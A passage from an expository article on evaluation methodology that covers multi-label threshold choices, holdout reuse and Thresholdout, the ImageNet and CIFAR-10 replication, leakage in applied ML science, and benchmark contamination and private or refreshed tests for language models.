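| Taken from the test labels | 0.276 | 0.417 | 0.483 | 0.641 |
| Probability above 50% | 0.208 | 0.344 | 0.183 | 0.458 |
| Threshold tuned for each label | 0.269 | 0.390 | 0.482 | 0.535 |

Compared with tuned thresholds, using the true label counts adds almost nothing to macro-F1, but it adds 0.03 to micro-F1 for the bloggers and 0.11 for the proteins. The larger gain for the proteins makes sense, since they have 38 labels on average, while 72% of the bloggers have exactly one. Some of the gain in micro-F1 may also come from Lin and colleagues having tuned the thresholds for macro-F1.

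When every node has exactly one label, the number of labels is known in advance and using it is legitimate. Lin and colleagues suggest that some researchers carried this habit over to nodes with several labels. Others cited precedent, particularly the 2014 DeepWalk paper. Some said they wanted to avoid thresholds because the choice of threshold can greatly change the results. Two 2018 papers objected to the practice and used the 50% rule instead, which gave much lower scores than other papers reported.

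The order of the three embedding methods that Lin and colleagues compared did not change under honest prediction, but the distances between them did.

### Why repeated use voids the guarantee

Researchers who see only each model's total test score, and never the individual test labels, can still overfit to a test set by using those scores to decide what to build next.

A held-out score is trustworthy because the model does not depend on the test items. For a model fixed in advance and a test set of n random items, the probability that the measured accuracy is off by τ or more is at most 2e^(−2τ²n). With 10,000 items and an error of 3 percentage points, this bound is about 0.00000003. The bound grows in proportion to the number of models tested, so even with a million models chosen beforehand, the chance that any score is off by 3 points or more is at most about 3%.

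*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) explains how the guarantee of an accurate score weakens when each model depends on earlier scores. If a researcher learns only whether each new model beat the previous best, and designs the next one accordingly, then after 25 such answers the next model could be any of 2²⁵, or about 34 million. The guarantee has to cover all of them. With a failure probability of 0.00000003 for each, the bound on the total is about 1, so the scores may still be accurate but are no longer guaranteed to be. In general, if the results seen so far can be written in k bits, the bound on the probability of failure grows by a factor of up to 2ᵏ. A score with several decimals carries more than one bit, so the guarantee can be lost after fewer than 25 scores.

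One simulation shows how misleading scores on a reused held-out set can be. It uses 10,000 training items and 10,000 held-out items, each with 10,000 attributes. The attributes and labels are random, so no classifier can have a true accuracy above 50%. The analyst keeps an attribute if its correlation with the label has the same sign in both sets and exceeds one standard deviation of chance variation in each. She then classifies items by a vote over the kept attributes, using the sign of each attribute's correlation.

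About 500 attributes pass by chance, because 32% exceed the threshold in training and 16% of those also exceed it in the same direction in the held-out set. Each has an accidental correlation with the held-out labels, on average about 1.5 standard deviations, or 0.015. When the 500 attributes vote on an item's label, their votes favour the correct label by about 7.6 on average, with a standard deviation of √500, or 22.4. This gives 63% accuracy on the held-out set, compared with 50% on fresh data. Dwork and colleagues report just over 63% on both the training and held-out sets.

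They also designed Thresholdout, a safer way to reuse a held-out set. The analyst sends each question, such as a model's accuracy, to a program. If the training and held-out answers are close, the program returns only the training answer. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-out answer with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. The held-out set then needs to grow with the logarithm of the number of questions, and with at most about the square root of the budget. In the simulation, this kept the reported accuracy near 50%.

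The constants in the proof are very large. For 1,000 questions, an error of 5 points, a failure probability of 5% and a budget of 10, the theorem requires about 70 million held-out items. Dwork and colleagues used much looser settings in their simulation and say that those in the proof are not meant for direct use.

Theory describes the worst case, and ordinary researchers are not trying to overfit the test set. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues examined over a hundred Kaggle competitions. Competitors could check their models repeatedly against a public ranking, while a separate test set, used only once, decided the winners. Roelofs and colleagues compared the two rankings and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

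### Rebuilding the ImageNet test set

ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, was the main benchmark for image classification for about a decade, so researchers compared many models on the same held-out images. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new test set of 10,000 images by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. They took photographs from the same website and a similar period, and gave paid annotators the original instructions. They did the same for CIFAR-10, a smaller benchmark, with 2,000 new images.

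Every model scored lower on the new images, by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. Sampling error is only about 1 point, so chance can't explain the drop. Either the models had adapted to the old test images, or the new images were harder.

Recht and colleagues separated these explanations by comparing old and new models. Later models' lead over earlier ones grew on the new images. If reuse were to blame, the lead should have shrunk, because later models came after more rounds of tuning on the old test set. On ImageNet, the new accuracy is close to 1.11 times the old accuracy minus 20.2 points, so models with 70% and 80% on the old images would get about 57.5% and 68.6% on the new ones, widening the gap from 10 points to about 11. On CIFAR-10, the multiplier was 1.69 instead of 1.11. The order of the models hardly changed on either benchmark.

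They concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest candidate images, the models recovered almost exactly their original accuracy.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, explained most of the drop. Recht and colleagues had tried to match the old and new images by how often annotators agreed that an image showed its class. With few annotators per image, this measure is noisy, and some doubtful images scored high by luck. Selecting images with high scores therefore let in some that were worse than they seemed, much as choosing a checkpoint by its test score favours checkpoints that got lucky. After Engstrom and colleagues corrected for this, 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. Reusing the test set can account for at most that remainder, unless their correction was too large.

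Test set size can explain why the effect is small on ImageNet and large in anomaly detection. ImageNet's original held-out set has 50,000 images. A measured accuracy of 75% has a standard deviation of about 0.2 points on a set of that size and 3 points on a set of 200 items. Taking the best of 20 equally good models therefore adds about 0.4 points on the larger set and nearly 6 on the smaller one. Many graph datasets have small test and training sets, which is why a second random split was enough to reorder the models that Shchur and colleagues compared.

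### Leakage across the sciences

These examples come from benchmarks, where other researchers can rerun the code. Errors are harder to spot in applied science, where a model's score often serves as evidence for a claim. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) counted 294 papers affected by leakage. The latest version of their list has 648, drawn from 41 surveys and audits.

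Fourteen of the 41 entries in the list mention papers with no separate test set, and nine mention papers that chose their input variables using training and test data together, as in the simulation with random attributes. Eleven report dependence between training and test items, the problem that structured splits address. One of these, a 2012 entry from molecular biology that found the error in 42 of 59 papers, appears to be Park and Marcotte's study of protein pairs. Nearly a quarter of the 648 papers in the total come from one survey of legal prediction, which found problems in 156 of 171 papers.

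Kapoor and Narayanan examined four political science papers on predicting civil wars, all of which reported that complex models beat logistic regression, a decades-old method. The papers' errors included filling in missing values using the training and test data together, and using inputs that stood in for the outcome. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected these errors, the complex models did not do substantially better than logistic regression. Nobody could have found the errors, or UB-GOLD's checkpoint rule, by reading the papers alone. Kapoor and Narayanan propose that authors fill in a form explaining why each type of leakage is absent, but readers can verify the form only if the authors also release the data and working code.

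Discarding an official test set can cause leakage too. Vangala, Peddi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims*, studied a public set of children's chest X-rays labelled as normal or pneumonia. Some researchers pool its official training and test sets and split them again at random. Vangala and colleagues trained a classifier only on properties of the image files, such as their dimensions and size. Its balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on sick and healthy children) was 0.992 when they trained and tested it within the original training pool, and 0.496 on the official test set. A random split of the pooled data would leave much of this shortcut in both the training and test sets.

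### Private and refreshed tests for language models

Developers train language models on much of the public web, which includes benchmark questions and answers. One way to check for a leak is to reword the questions and see whether the score falls. In *CleanScore*, Opoku (2026) deliberately leaked test items into the fine-tuning data of four models. Accuracy on the leaked items rose by 25 points on average compared with items that had not leaked. It also rose by 19 points on rewordings that the models had never seen, so a check based on rewording would miss about three-quarters of the effect. Opoku's own audit method found no sign of a leak in five open models, but this is only mild reassurance because the method detected a planted leak in only one of two model families.

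*When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) reviews other detectors and notes that they often disagree and that developers can evade them. It adds that a non-significant result from a leakage test means little unless the test's designers also calculate how large a leak the test could have detected.

Testing on a different benchmark may not reveal the problem either, because a leak can raise scores on tests that did not leak. *Gaperon* (2025) deliberately trained some versions of its French and English language models on benchmark test sets. Scores on benchmarks left out of this training did not fall, and one of them, a test of medical knowledge, rose by up to 17 points. Perhaps the test questions taught some relevant facts or a familiar answer format.

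Another response is to keep the questions secret. *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025), which tests whether AI agents can fix and extend software, published 731 of its 1,865 tasks, kept 276 from private companies confidential, and set aside 858 to check later for overfitting to the public ones. The 858 come from different code repositories, so this is also a structured split, grouped by repository.

Other benchmarks test models on newer data. *SIExBench* (2026), a benchmark for repairing software that exposes sensitive information, reports separate scores for 105 tasks from before the latest training cutoff of the models tested and 56 from after it. It also blocks internet access during the test, but a provider's own servers may still search the web on the model's behalf. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) describes a benchmark that is rebuilt each time from six months of new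 scientific papers and asks models to reorder passages, fill gaps or predict what follows. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) uses no questions and measures how well a model predicts newly collected text. It warns that a recent publication date alone does not guarantee clean data, since new text can repeat old text.

Private and refreshed tests have limits of their own:

Testing a model through its provider's servers means sending the questions to those servers, so questions kept from the public may not be secret from the provider. A provider can also gain access by funding a test set. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, and all but 12 are private. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 of the questions, owns them, and can see the problems and solutions, except for 50 held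 back. A score of 50% on 50 questions has a standard deviation of 7 percentage points, so the held-back questions can reveal a large leak but not a small one.

When a benchmark's questions are private, outsiders cannot correct errors in them. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* announced a new version of the benchmark after an audit had found errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the models ranked similarly on the new version but all scored higher. As with ImageNet, the order of the models was more reliable than their absolute scores.

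*M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, keeps its test set private and publishes only examples that are not part of it, so other researchers cannot rerun the test and have to trust the published ranking.

A model may do worse on private questions than on public ones because the private ones are harder. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends matching the two sets on measurable signs of difficulty, and cites a 2025 comparison in which models did about three times as well on a public coding benchmark as on control tasks. It notes that a gap can remain even when the sets pass the matching checks, and that this may come from familiarity with well-known repositories as well as from leaked solutions. Refreshed tests have the same problem, because a change in score between editions can reflect changes in both the models and the questions.

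Even a secret test set becomes less reliable if developers submit many models and use the scores to choose among them. The bound of Dwork and colleagues depends on how much information the scores reveal, whether or not anyone has seen the questions. Replacing the questions resets that amount. Developers commonly do this by collecting new questions that current models get wrong, but *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, summarises a proof by the institute's researchers that progress on such benchmarks can stall after a few rounds.
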